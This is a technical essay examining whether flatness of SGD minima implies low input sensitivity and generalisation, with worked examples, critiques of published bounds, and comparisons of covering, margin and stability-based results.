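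*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the modified-loss analysis to Adam. Li and colleagues summarise it as showing that full-batch Adam tends to increase sharpness when its average of squared gradients has a longer memory than its average of gradients, as it does in the usual settings. Their own analysis includes gradient noise and covers a longer period, after the training loss has become small. Under those conditions, Adam reduces a different form of sharpness from SGD. When the training labels are noisy, SGD reduces the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots.

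SGD and Adam can favour different minima. Suppose one minimum has diagonal entries 4 and 4, and another has 9 and 0. The sums are 8 and 9, so SGD favours the first. The sums of square roots are 4 and 3, so Adam favours the second, where the loss depends on fewer weights. Li and colleagues found that this preference helped Adam in a regression problem where only a few inputs mattered, but not in a matrix factorisation problem, where a good solution need not have many zeros. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) suggests more generally that each optimiser of this kind favours minima that are flat by its own measure of distance, and warns against comparing sharpness values directly between SGD and Adam.

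For a network that interpolates its training data under the squared loss, the sum that SGD reduces equals the mean squared parameter gradient in Ma and Ying's argument. Adam reduces a different form of sharpness, so it may settle on weights with larger parameter gradients than SGD would.

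## Why would stability under weight changes bring stability under input changes?

The second claim in the chain is that a network whose outputs change little when its weights change also has low input sensitivity. This need not hold for every function with adjustable parameters, but the first layer of a neural network multiplies the input by weights, so a small change to the input can affect the later layers in the same way as a small change to the first-layer weights. *Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019) uses this correspondence to relate flatness in the first-layer weights to robustness against input noise, and Ma and Ying turn it into an inequality.

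### The first-layer inequality

Take a network with a single output $f$. Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, and let $\delta$ be the vector of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the entries of $Wx$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the output only through entry $i$ of $Wx$, which changes at rate $x_j$, so the derivative with respect to that weight is $\delta_i x_j$. The input coordinate $x_j$ affects every entry $i$, at rate $W_{ij}$, so its derivative is $\sum_i W_{ij}\delta_i$. In matrix form,

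$$\nabla_W f = \delta x^T, \qquad \nabla_x f = W^T\delta.$$

Both gradients contain $\delta$. The first has norm exactly $\|\delta\|\,\|x\|$, and the second has norm at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm. Eliminating $\delta$ gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

For example, let a network have two inputs, two ReLU units and output weights (1, 1), with

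$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (3, 4).$$

Then $Wx = (3, 8)$, both units are active, and the output is 11. Since $\delta = (1, 1)$, the input gradient is (1, 2), with length 2.24. The first-layer gradient has rows (3, 4) and (3, 4), with length 7.07. The spectral norm of $W$ is 2 and the length of $x$ is 5, so the bound is 2/5 × 7.07, or 2.83. The bound is higher than the true value of 2.24 because $\delta$ does not lie along the direction that $W$ stretches most.

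Ma and Ying then square both sides and average over the $n$ training examples. They use the shortest training input in the denominator and include the gradients of all the other weights $w$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\|W\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_w f(x_i)\|^2$$

When the network fits its data exactly under the squared loss, the last average equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A flat minimum, meaning one where this sum is small, therefore limits the average squared input gradient at the training points.

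Both simplifications loosen the bound. In the example, the derivatives with respect to the output weights are 3 and 8, which brings the length of the whole parameter gradient to 11.1 and the bound to 4.44. Using the shortest input can loosen it more. If 999 training inputs have length 10 and one has length 1, the factor $1/\min_i\|x_i\|$ is 1, although $1/\|x_i\|$ is 0.1 for the other 999. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) bounds the average size of the input gradient instead of its average square, so it can replace the factor with the root mean square of $1/\|x_i\|$, which is about 0.105 here.

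### Rescaling the layers

If we multiply $W$ by 10 and divide the output weights by 10, the network still computes the same function, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. However, its gradients with respect to the weights are very different.

| Length of gradient at x = (3, 4) | Original | W × 10, output weights ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.24 | 2.24 |
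| First-layer weights | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Output weights | 8.54 | 85.4 |
| All weights | 11.1 | 85.4 |
| Bound from the first-layer gradient | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The first-layer gradient has fallen tenfold without any change in input sensitivity. The inequality still holds, because $\|W\|$ has risen tenfold. We can therefore infer little about input sensitivity from a small first-layer gradient unless we also know the size of the first-layer weights.

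Ma and Ying acknowledge this problem but reply that SGD does not find such lopsided solutions. Their reason is a quantity that training approximately preserves. Take one ReLU unit with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weights $v$. Replacing them with $cu$ and $v/c$ leaves the loss unchanged for every positive $c$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$ this gives

$$u\cdot\nabla_u L - v\cdot\nabla_v L = 0.$$

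Under gradient flow, the rate of change of $\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2$ is −2 times the left-hand side, which is zero, so the difference stays constant. For the first unit in the example, the difference is 0 in the original network and 99.99 in the rescaled one, so gradient flow cannot get from one network to the other.

Real training takes finite steps, and each step adds $\alpha^2(\|\nabla_u L\|^2 - \|\nabla_v L\|^2)$ to the difference. In the rescaled network, the smaller, outgoing weight has the larger gradient, so finite steps push the unit back towards balance. The reply therefore still holds at large learning rates, where the stability argument is strongest.

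Flatness itself also favours balance if we count all the weights. In the example, multiplying $W$ by $c$ and dividing the output weights by $c$ makes the total squared parameter gradient $50/c^2 + 73c^2$, which is smallest when $c$ is about 0.91, close to the original network. Rescaling can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp, but not arbitrarily flat. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) similarly proves that at the flattest minima of linear networks (networks without ReLUs) trained with a squared loss, the gain from the input to each intermediate layer does not change drastically from one layer to the next. The paper's experiments suggest that this is also typical of nonlinear networks.

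Ma and Ying also measured the first-layer norm in their fully connected networks. On average it rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps and 2.26 after 20,000, then levelled off at 2.27. The norm therefore did not keep growing in these networks, although the squared factor in the bound still grew nearly fivefold. The average does not show whether the norm differed between networks trained with different learning rates. If the flatter networks had larger first-layer weights, their bounds on input sensitivity might be no lower.

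Chen and colleagues make this objection and support it with experiments. In some cases, they found that input sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness (which they define as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues) but negatively with the right-hand side of the first-layer bound. They attribute the difference to the bound's prefactor, which depends on the first-layer weights and the inputs. In these cases, sharpness was therefore a better guide to input sensitivity than the bound meant to explain their connection.

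A linear function of two inputs shows that no better proof could remove the factor $\|W\|$. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the only training example be $x = (1, 0)$ with correct output 1. Any weights with $w_1 = 1$ fit this example, and the parameter gradient there is $(1, 0)$ whatever $w_2$ is. The input gradient is $(1, w_2)$, so if $w_2 = 100$ its length is about 100, although the minimum is no sharper than at $w_2 = 0$. The same applies to a first-layer weight attached to a pixel that is zero in every training image. Gradient descent never changes such a weight, so the network's sensitivity to that pixel depends on the weight's initial value, not on flatness.

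Flatness can also be measured in a way that rescaling does not affect. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) does this by treating all rescaled versions of a network as a single point. In a two-layer ReLU network, we can describe each unit by the direction of its incoming weights and by a strength, which is the length of the incoming weights times the outgoing weight. The two units in the example have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths 1 and 2, both before and after rescaling. Miyagawa proves that flatness in this sense also limits the input gradient. This removes the ambiguity caused by rescaling, but the bound still contains a factor for the size of the first layer. The bound also relies on an exact fit under the squared loss, and Miyagawa notes that the identity behind it does not hold under cross-entropy.

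### Using all the layers

The first-layer argument works at any fully connected layer. Let $h_{i-1}(x)$ be the input to layer $i$, with $h_0(x) = x$, and let $\delta_i$ be the derivative of the output with respect to the sums that layer $i$ computes. The squared gradient with respect to the layer's weights and biases is $\|\delta_i\|^2(1 + \|h_{i-1}\|^2)$, where the 1 comes from the biases. A change in the network's input reaches layer $i$ through all the earlier layers, so the input gradient is at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|W_i\|\,\|\partial h_{i-1}/\partial x\|$. Eliminating $\delta_i$ and adding up over the $l$ layers gives what Dherin and colleagues call the transfer theorem. For a single output it is

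$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \le \frac{\|\nabla_w f\|^2}{T_1^2 + \dots + T_l^2}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\sqrt{1 + \|h_{i-1}(x)\|^2}}{\|W_i\|\,\|\partial h_{i-1}/\partial x\|}.$$

$T_i$ is called the transfer function of layer $i$. If the network has several outputs, each $T_i$ must also be divided by the square root of the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. For a ten-class image classifier, this makes the bound on the squared Jacobian norm ten times weaker.

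The example has no biases, so we can drop the 1. The squared transfer functions are then 25/4 = 6.25 for the first layer and 73/8 = 9.125 for the second, which sum to 15.375. The squared parameter gradient is 123, and 123/15.375 = 8, so the bound on the input gradient is √8 ≈ 2.83. This is tighter than the 4.44 we got by putting the whole parameter gradient into the first-layer bound. After the rescaling, the squared parameter gradient is 7,300.5 and the sum is 912.6, so the bound is still 2.83.

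Reducing the squared parameter gradient therefore lowers the bound on the squared input gradient only if, as Dherin and colleagues state, the sum of the squared transfer functions falls more slowly during training. If the squared parameter gradient halves while the sum falls to a quarter of its value, the bound doubles.

One concern is that the bound may be looser late in training, when the network is close to its final weights. In a ReLU network without biases, $T_i$ is at most $\|x\|/\|W_i\|$, so large weights make it small. Dherin and colleagues (2021) expect the spectral norms of the layers to be near zero at the start of training and to grow later unless something holds them down. The bound would then be tightest early in training, when the implicit gradient penalty is also strongest, and would loosen as the weights grow.

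The 2021 paper also suggests that deeper networks may be pushed more strongly towards low sensitivity, because each layer adds a positive term to the denominator. But each layer also adds its own gradient to the numerator. In the example, the ratio is 50/6.25 = 8 for the first layer and 73/9.125 = 8 for the second, so including the second layer does not improve the bound.

From the second layer onwards, the transfer functions also depend on $\partial h_{i-1}/\partial x$, the input sensitivity of the earlier part of the network. At the last layer, the theorem only restates the chain rule, by which the network's input sensitivity is at most the size of the output weights times the input sensitivity of everything before them. Only the first-layer term links stability under weight changes to stability under input changes without depending on the input sensitivity of part of the network.

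### Convolutional layers

These derivations treat every entry of $W$ as a separate weight. A convolutional layer instead applies the same weights at many positions in the image, and the effects of changing a shared weight can cancel. Suppose a filter with one weight $w = 1$ looks at two pixels, and the output is

$$f = 100\,\text{ReLU}(wx_1) - 100\,\text{ReLU}(wx_2).$$

At $x = (1, 1)$, changing $w$ affects both terms equally, so the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. The derivatives with respect to the two output weights have size 1, so the whole parameter gradient has length 1.41. But the input gradient is (100, −100), which has length 141. Under the first-layer inequality, that length would be at most 1.

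Ma and Ying list convolutional networks among those with the structure their argument needs, and Chen and colleagues count convolutions as linear layers in their analysis. The example shows that the inequality does not carry over when a layer shares its weights. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a photograph, where the filter is applied to many different patches, so flatness and low sensitivity may still occur together. But experiments would have to establish this for convolutional networks.

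### Do the two gradients move together?

Ma and Ying compared the root-mean-square parameter gradient with the root-mean-square input gradient, both at the training points. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units on 5,000 FashionMNIST images from five of the ten classes. They also trained a much narrower version of VGG-11, a convolutional network, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They varied the learning rate with a batch size of 20, then the batch size with a learning rate of 0.1. They ran each setting five times, for 100,000 steps each time.

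The two gradients were strongly correlated in both networks. The large learning rates and small batches that gave small parameter gradients also tended to give small input gradients. A 14-layer residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 gave similar results. In most cases the correlation also held for higher moments, which give more weight to the examples with the largest gradients.

In the fully connected network, the input gradient and the first-layer gradient share the factor $\delta$, so some correlation between their sizes is likely. The ratio of the input gradient's norm to the first-layer gradient's norm is $\|W^T\delta\|/(\|\delta\|\,\|x\|)$, which in the worked example lies between 0.2 and 0.4 for any $\delta$. If the first-layer weights are similar across networks, this ratio can vary only within such a range. But the experiments do not show that flatness caused the low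 sensitivity, because the learning rate and batch size could have affected both gradients separately.

Chen and colleagues also tracked sharpness and sensitivity during training. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with a squared loss, batches of 20 and learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and averaged over five random starts. They measured sensitivity by the spectral norm of the input-output Jacobian, averaged over 100 inputs. Once the training loss was very low, sharpness and sensitivity fell together, and both ended lower with larger learning rates. The settings are fixed within a run, so differences in settings cannot explain why the two fell together, but some other change during training could have lowered both.

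They extended the comparison to 181 pretrained vision transformers with different architectures and training procedures. The factors in the bound can vary a lot between such networks, so they adjusted sharpness for the size of the weights and normalised the sensitivity measure. With these adjustments, they again found a positive correlation.

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and measured its geometric complexity. With batches of 512, they tried five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.2, they tried eight batch sizes from 8 to 1,024. They trained three networks for each setting, and all reached a training loss of zero. Geometric complexity was lower with larger learning rates and smaller batches. They found the same pattern in fully connected networks on MNIST and when they added momentum to SGD.

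With Adam, larger learning rates still lowered geometric complexity for most of training, but the effect of batch size was unclear. Dherin and colleagues suggest that Adam's rescaling of gradients may interfere. This fits the earlier point that Adam and SGD tend towards different kinds of flatness.

Geometric complexity depends on the scale of the logits, so these results don't show whether large learning rates and small batches made the network smoother relative to its margins or only kept its logits small.

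A more direct test is to change flatness without changing the learning rate or batch size. Dherin and colleagues did this by adding a constant times the squared gradient of the batch loss to the loss of a ResNet18. Geometric complexity fell as they increased the constant. This is better evidence that pressure towards flatness reduces input sensitivity. But they measured each network when its test accuracy was highest, so the networks may have fitted their training data to different degrees. A network that has fitted its data less may have lower geometric complexity even without any effect of flatness.

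They also tried label noise, because adding noise to the labels during SGD with a squared loss favours small parameter gradients. When they mislabelled up to 25 per cent of the training images, geometric complexity fell as the share of wrong labels rose. However, they changed the labels once, before training, rather than adding fresh noise throughout. They again measured geometric complexity at the highest test accuracy, which a network may reach before it has fitted the wrong labels. The result is therefore weak evidence for the link between parameter gradients and input gradients.

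### Badger's theorem

Badger gives a different proof that stability carries over from weights to inputs. Theorem 1 is that stable model configurations generalise, but under Badger's definition of "generalise", this is only a version of the second claim.

The proof starts from weights $\theta$ at which a small change $c$ barely affects the loss. Badger argues that for every such $c$ there is an input change $d$ such that the network with weights $\theta + c$ has the same loss on the input $a$ as the original network has on $a + d$. Since $c$ barely affects the loss, $d$ barely affects it too. Badger concludes that the loss is stable under input changes.

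The argument fails because it only establishes that each small weight change has a matching harmless input change, whereas the conclusion requires every small input change to be harmless. In the linear example with $w = (1, 100)$ and $x = (1, 0)$, adding 0.01 to either the first weight or the first input raises the output by 0.01. But adding 0.01 to the second input raises the output by 1, which no small weight change can do at this $x$.

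A smaller problem is that a matching input change need not exist. If every weight in a one-layer network is zero, changing the input has no effect, but changing the weights does. Another small problem is that Badger's definition of stability requires the loss at $\theta$ minus the loss at $\theta + c$ to be small, without taking the absolute value. Any increase in the loss, however large, satisfies this definition, so Badger presumably meant the size of the difference.

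The proof can be repaired for a fully connected first layer by starting from the input change. Given a change $d$, we want a weight change $\Delta W$ such that $(W + \Delta W)x = W(x + d)$. One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,x^T}{\|x\|^2},$$

because multiplying it by $x$ gives $Wd$. Its length is $\|Wd\|/\|x\|$, which is at most $\|W\|\,\|d\|/\|x\|$. In the two-unit example, adding 0.5 to the second input changes $Wx$ from (3, 8) to (3, 9). Adding 0.12 and 0.16 to the second unit's two weights does the same, and the length of that weight change is 0.2.

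So if the loss on an example is stable under all first-layer weight changes up to length $r$, it is stable under all input changes up to length $r\|x\|/\|W\|$. This holds for any loss function and changes of any size, because the input change and the matching weight change give exactly the same output. It also works for deep networks without inverting each layer in turn, as Badger proposes. Ma and Ying use the same construction to extend their bound from the training points to small regions around them, assuming the parameter gradient does not become much larger near the solution.

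The repaired argument requires stability on each example, but a flat minimum guarantees only that the average training loss is stable. If the average over 50,000 images stays below 0.001, the loss on a single image could still be as high as 50. Cross-entropy loss can also be stable while the logits change a lot, as in the earlier example of a confident classifier.

### How tight is the bound?

The limit that stability places on the input gradient can be too loose to be useful in practice. In the earlier example with a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, Ma and Ying's ceiling allowed a mean squared parameter gradient of 20 million, which is a root mean square of nearly 4,500. If the factor $\|W\|/\|x\|$ is 1, the input gradient can be just as large. An input change of length 0.0002 could then move the output by about 1, which is the distance between two labels coded as 0 and 1.

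We can tighten this bound when the network fits its data exactly under the squared loss, because each training example then contributes curvature in only one direction. With 5,000 examples, at most 5,000 of the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive. Each is at most $2/\alpha$, or 20, so their sum is at most 100,000 and the root-mean-square gradient is at most 316.

Miyagawa's argument gives a much better bound for small batches. Let $g_i$ be the parameter gradient for example $i$, and let $F$ be the mean of $\|g_i\|^2$ over the training set. Near the minimum, an SGD step multiplies the displacement by $I - \alpha A$, where $A$ is the average of $g_ig_i^T$ over the batch. Suppose the squared displacement does not grow on average, whatever direction it starts in. Adding up this condition over a full set of perpendicular directions gives

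$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{Tr}(A^2) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{Tr}(A) = 2F.$$

In a batch of $B$ examples, $\text{Tr}(A^2)$ is at least $\frac{1}{B^2}\sum\|g_i\|^4$, and the average of this is at least $F^2/B$. Therefore

$$F \le \frac{2B}{\alpha}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of weights. With batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, $F$ is at most 400, so the root-mean-square gradient is at most 20. With batches of 1,024, that limit rises to 143. Miyagawa proves the result for a version of SGD that moves in coordinates unaffected by rescaling, but the algebra is the same for ordinary SGD and ordinary weights.

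Miyagawa tested the theory on two-layer networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. Of 32 runs, 28 fitted the data, and all 28 satisfied the inequality between flatness and input sensitivity. In a representative run with 40 units, the sum of curvatures rose as the training loss fell. The inequality limits how steep a network can become, but the network may still get steeper during training.

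The factor $\|W\|/\|x\|$ can tighten the final bound. A FashionMNIST image has 784 pixels, so its length is typically about 28 when the pixels are scaled to have mean zero and variance 1. With a first-layer norm of 2.27, the factor is about 0.08, so a parameter gradient of 20 implies an input gradient of at most 1.6. An input change of length 0.6, about 2 per cent of the image's length, could still move the output by about 1.

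## Does low sensitivity guarantee a low test error?

The third claim in the chain is that a network with low input sensitivity makes few errors on new data. The basic argument for it is short. Suppose a network $f$ with one output agrees with the correct answer $f^*$ at every training point, and let their Lipschitz constants be $C$ and $C^*$. If a test point $x$ lies within distance $\delta$ of a training point $x_i$, then

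$$|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le |f(x)-f(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)| \le (C+C^*)\,\delta.$$

With $C=2$, $C^*=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.3.

The argument requires that the network fits its training data, that the correct answer changes slowly with the input (unlike, for example, whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones), and that test points lie near training points. The last condition requires the most data.

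### How many examples does nearness need?

A grid with a spacing of 0.1 in a ten-dimensional unit cube needs about ten values along each axis, or $10^{10}$ points in total. Even then, a test point in the middle of a grid cell is 0.16 from the nearest grid point. With 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the spacing would be about 0.34. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and a grid with only two values per coordinate would need about $10^{925}$ points.

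The usual reply is that real images lie near a data manifold of much lower dimension. Covering an $m$-dimensional manifold takes roughly $(c/r)^m$ balls of radius $r$, where $c$ depends on the manifold's size and shape but not on the number of pixels. With $n$ training examples, a typical test point is therefore about $c\,n^{-1/m}$ from the nearest one. If $c=1$ and $n=50{,}000$, this distance is 0.11 for $m=5$, 0.34 for $m=10$ and 0.58 for $m=20$. Halving this distance takes $2^m$ times as much data, which is 32 times as much for $m=5$ and about a million times as much for $m=20$.

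The reply therefore works only if the dimension is very low. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the outputs of a network's layers, called embeddings, concentrate on low-dimensional structures. But training helps produce the embeddings, so a theory of generalisation has to partly explain why their dimension is low.

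### Robustness and margins

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turn the argument about nearness into a general theorem. They divide the space of labelled examples into $N$ cells, chosen before seeing the training data. A learning algorithm is robust if, whenever a training example and another example share a cell, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most $\tau$. If no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-q$ the generalisation gap in loss is at most

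$$\tau + M\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/q)}{n}}.$$

The first term covers differences within cells. The second covers the chance that the training set contains too many examples from some cells and too few from others. For each cell, take the absolute difference between its share of the training set and its true probability. The probability that these differences add up to more than $\lambda$ is at most $2^N e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$, and setting this bound equal to $q$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the square root. The second term also covers test examples in cells with no training examples, so the theorem does not require every test point to be near a training point.

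The bound is informative only when there are more examples than cells. With $10^{10}$ cells, the second term falls below $M$ only once there are about 14 billion examples. Larger cells reduce $N$ but increase $\tau$. If $\tau$ is proportional to the cell width and the data are $m$-dimensional, the best choice of width gives a bound that shrinks like $n^{-1/(m+2)}$. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) notes that robustness bounds are generally not tight. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) also points out that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm.

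Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, connect the theorem to the input-output Jacobian. They define the margin of a training example as the radius of the largest ball around it in which the classifier gives the correct class. Let $g$ be the difference between the correct class's logit and the next highest, and suppose the Jacobian's spectral norm is at most $L$ throughout the ball. Moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the vector of logits by at most $Lr$, and the difference between two logits by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$. The margin is therefore at least

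$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

For example, a logit difference of 4 and a spectral norm of 10 guarantee a margin of 0.28. Rescaling the logits multiplies $g$ and $L$ by the same factor, so this bound avoids the scale problem described earlier. Sokolić and colleagues multiply by $\sqrt2$ where they should divide, so their version of the bound is twice as large as it should be.

If every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$, we can use cells of width $\gamma$ and set $\tau$ to zero. For $K$ classes and data on an $m$-dimensional manifold, the gap in error rates is then at most about

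$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\cdot K\,(2c/\gamma)^m}{n}}.$$

The network's depth and width do not appear in the bound. It also does not assume that the correct answer changes slowly as the input changes, because the cells are defined by labels as well as inputs. If neighbouring inputs had different labels, no classifier could fit them all with a large margin.

This bound also grows quickly with the dimension $m$. For ten classes, 50,000 examples, $c=1$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $m=10$, the bound on the gap is about 1,700, although the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. With the other values unchanged, the bound is below 1 only for three dimensions or fewer. It also depends on the smallest margin in the training set, so a single mislabelled photograph close to correctly labelled ones can make the bound too large to be useful. Xu and Mannor give a relaxed version in which only some of the training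 examples need to satisfy the condition.

*Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019) gives a different margin bound for networks with no training error. The bound combines the margins with Jacobian norms and the sizes of the hidden layers' outputs, so low input sensitivity alone is not enough to make it small.

### Ma and Ying's bound

Ma and Ying go further and derive a bound on test error from the stability of SGD. Their Theorem 6 assumes that the network fits its training data exactly under the squared loss, that the minimum is stable in the sense of $k$-th moments, and that the parameter gradient does not become much larger close to the solution. Let $p$ be the probability that a test point is more than $\delta$ from every training point. If the network's output and the correct answer never exceed $R$ in size, and the correct answer's gradient never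 exceeds $G$, then up to smaller terms

$$\text{mean squared test error} \lesssim A\,n^{1/k}\delta^2 + 2G^2\delta^2 + 4R^2p.$$

The factor $A$ collects the learning rate, batch size, number of weights, input dimension and size of the first-layer weights.

The first two terms have the same form as in the basic argument, with the errors squared. The factor $n^{1/k}$ appears because stability limits only an average over the training examples. If the average of the $k$-th powers of $n$ non-negative numbers is 1, one of the numbers can be as large as $n^{1/k}$. A test point may lie next to the training example with the largest gradient, so the bound has to allow for that gradient.

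For data on an $m$-dimensional manifold, $\delta$ shrinks like $n^{-1/m}$ and the first term scales like $n^{1/k-2/m}$, which goes to zero only if $m<2k$. Ma and Ying say that the dimension must be less than $k$, but their own condition, that $\delta$ must shrink faster than $n^{-1/(2k)}$, implies only that it must be less than $2k$.

Ordinary flatness corresponds to $k=1$, for which the bound goes to zero only if the data are one-dimensional. For ten-dimensional data, $k$ must be at least 6 for the bound to go to zero. At $k=6$, the first term shrinks like $n^{-1/30}$, so halving it takes about a billion times as much data. If the minimum were stable for every $k$ and the other factors stayed bounded, the rate would approach $n^{-1/5}$, and halving the term would take 32 times as much data. The theorem links SGD to test error in principle, but for realistic data it gives a useful guarantee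 only under much stronger stability than flatness.

### Why average sensitivity is not enough

The covering argument limits the slope everywhere between a test point and its neighbour. Most measures of input sensitivity are averages, so a bound that used an average would be more useful. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, present one. They average the squared Jacobian norm over the whole data distribution instead of the training points, and assume that the distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality:

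$$\text{Var}(u) \le \rho\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla u\|^2 \quad\text{for every differentiable function } u.$$

This means that a function with small gradients on average cannot vary much overall. For two classes with labels $\pm1$, let $a$ be a limit on the size of the network's mean output and $E$ a limit on its geometric complexity. Their Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least $1-q$, the test error is at most the share of training examples with an output margin of $\gamma$ or less, plus

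$$\frac{12\sqrt{\pi}}{\gamma n}\left(a+\sqrt{\frac{E\rho}{q}}\right) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2n}}.$$

The theorem is false. If it were true, it would greatly improve on the covering bounds, because the input dimension and the network's architecture do not appear directly in it. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a three-dimensional unit cube, the correct label is always +1, and there are 1,000 training examples. Let $f$ be −1 everywhere except in a ball of radius $10^{-6}$ around each training point, where it rises to +1 at the centre. A large enough ReLU network can closely approximate $f$, fitting every training example but getting almost every new input wrong.

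Its geometric complexity, the average squared slope over the cube, is still only 0.017, because the squared slope is $4\times10^{12}$ inside the balls but the balls fill only about $4.2\times10^{-15}$ of the cube. With $q=0.05$ and a margin just under 1, the theorem gives a test error of at most about 15 per cent, but the true error is practically 100 per cent. In higher dimensions such spikes contribute even less to the average.

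The mistake is in the step that measures how many functions have low geometric complexity. The proof covers the range of values a single output can take, but it needs to cover every combination of outputs that the functions can produce on the $n$ training points, and spikes can produce any combination.

The example is also a counterexample for geometric complexity measured at the training points. If each spike has a small flat top, the gradient at every training point is exactly zero. Gradient descent may well avoid such functions, but low average sensitivity does not rule them out, so explaining generalisation requires identifying what does. Munn and colleagues also report that geometric complexity tracked the generalisation gap while they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with both true and random labels. The error in the proof does not affect that observation.

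### Measuring nearness inside the network

Two photographs of cats may be far apart in pixel space but close together in a network's later layers. Yu and colleagues therefore apply the argument to embeddings. They split the network at a chosen layer and treat the outputs of that layer as the data. If the embeddings have intrinsic dimension $m$, the main part of their bound on the gap between test loss and training loss has the form

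$$(\text{sensitivity of the later layers} + \text{sensitivity of the best predictor}) \times n^{-1/m}.$$

Here the best predictor is the best possible function from the embedding to the label, and each sensitivity is a Lipschitz constant multiplied by a limit on the loss's gradient. The factor $n^{-1/m}$ describes how quickly a sample of embeddings approaches the full distribution in Wasserstein distance. This distance is how far, on average, one would have to move the sample's probability to turn it into the full distribution. The bound also includes a term for uncertain labels, which does not shrink as $n$ grows. One can choose the layer that gives the lowest total.

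This has the same structure as $(C+C^*)\delta$, with a better notion of distance. But Yu and colleagues prove it for a fixed network, whose weights do not depend on the $n$ examples. In that case, standard statistics already gives a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ for any bounded loss, whatever the dimension or sensitivity. The difficult case is a network trained on those same examples, because its weights depend on them and their embeddings are no longer an independent sample. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and measure the dimension on held-out images, but they compute the training loss on the training set, which the theorem does not cover.

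The argument does hold for trained networks at the input layer, because the training images are an independent sample whatever weights the network learns from them. But $m$ is then the dimension of the images in pixel space, so the advantage of using embeddings disappears.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, do bound the gap for trained models, using algorithmic stability. Their bound depends on the number of directions in which the trained model's parameter gradients vary. This number can be small when the data have low intrinsic dimension and the gradients change slowly with the input. However, they test the model on the training inputs with fresh noise in the labels, so the bound does not cover new inputs.

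The bounds that rely on nearness compare as follows for ten-dimensional data. Ma and Ying's is for the squared error.

| Bound | What must be small | Rate for dimension m | Data needed to halve it, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic argument | Slopes of network and correct answer | $n^{-1/m}$ | 1,024 times |
| Xu and Mannor | Change in loss within a cell | $n^{-1/(m+2)}$ | 4,096 times |
| Sokolić and colleagues | Jacobian near training points, relative to logit differences | $n^{-1/2}$ at a fixed margin | 4 times |
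| Ma and Ying, k = 6 | Parameter gradients and first-layer weights | $n^{1/k-2/m}$ | about a billion times |
| Yu and colleagues | Slopes after the chosen layer | $n^{-1/m}$ | 1,024 times |

The margin bound falls fastest as the training set grows, but it starts from a very large value. In the example above, reducing it from 1,700 to 0.1 would take about $10^{13}$ images.

### Stable minima in one dimension and in many

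For two-layer ReLU networks, the best rate that stability can guarantee depends strongly on the dimension, so slow rates in upper bounds may not be due only to weak proofs.

When the input has a single coordinate, stability does limit overfitting. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study regression with noisy labels, where Ma and Ying's theorem does not apply because it assumes an exact fit. They show that gradient descent cannot settle on a network that fits the noise exactly unless the learning rate $\alpha$ is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller. At any stable minimum, the total change in the function's slope, with changes near the edges of the data weighted less, is at most $1/\alpha-1/2$ plus terms for the noise and the error. A larger learning rate therefore forces the function to have fewer or gentler bends.

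If the training loss is also below the noise level, the mean squared error away from the edges shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-4/5}$, so ten times as much data reduces it about sixfold. However, the result limits how much the slope changes, not how large the slope is. A steep straight line therefore satisfies the limit despite its high input sensitivity.

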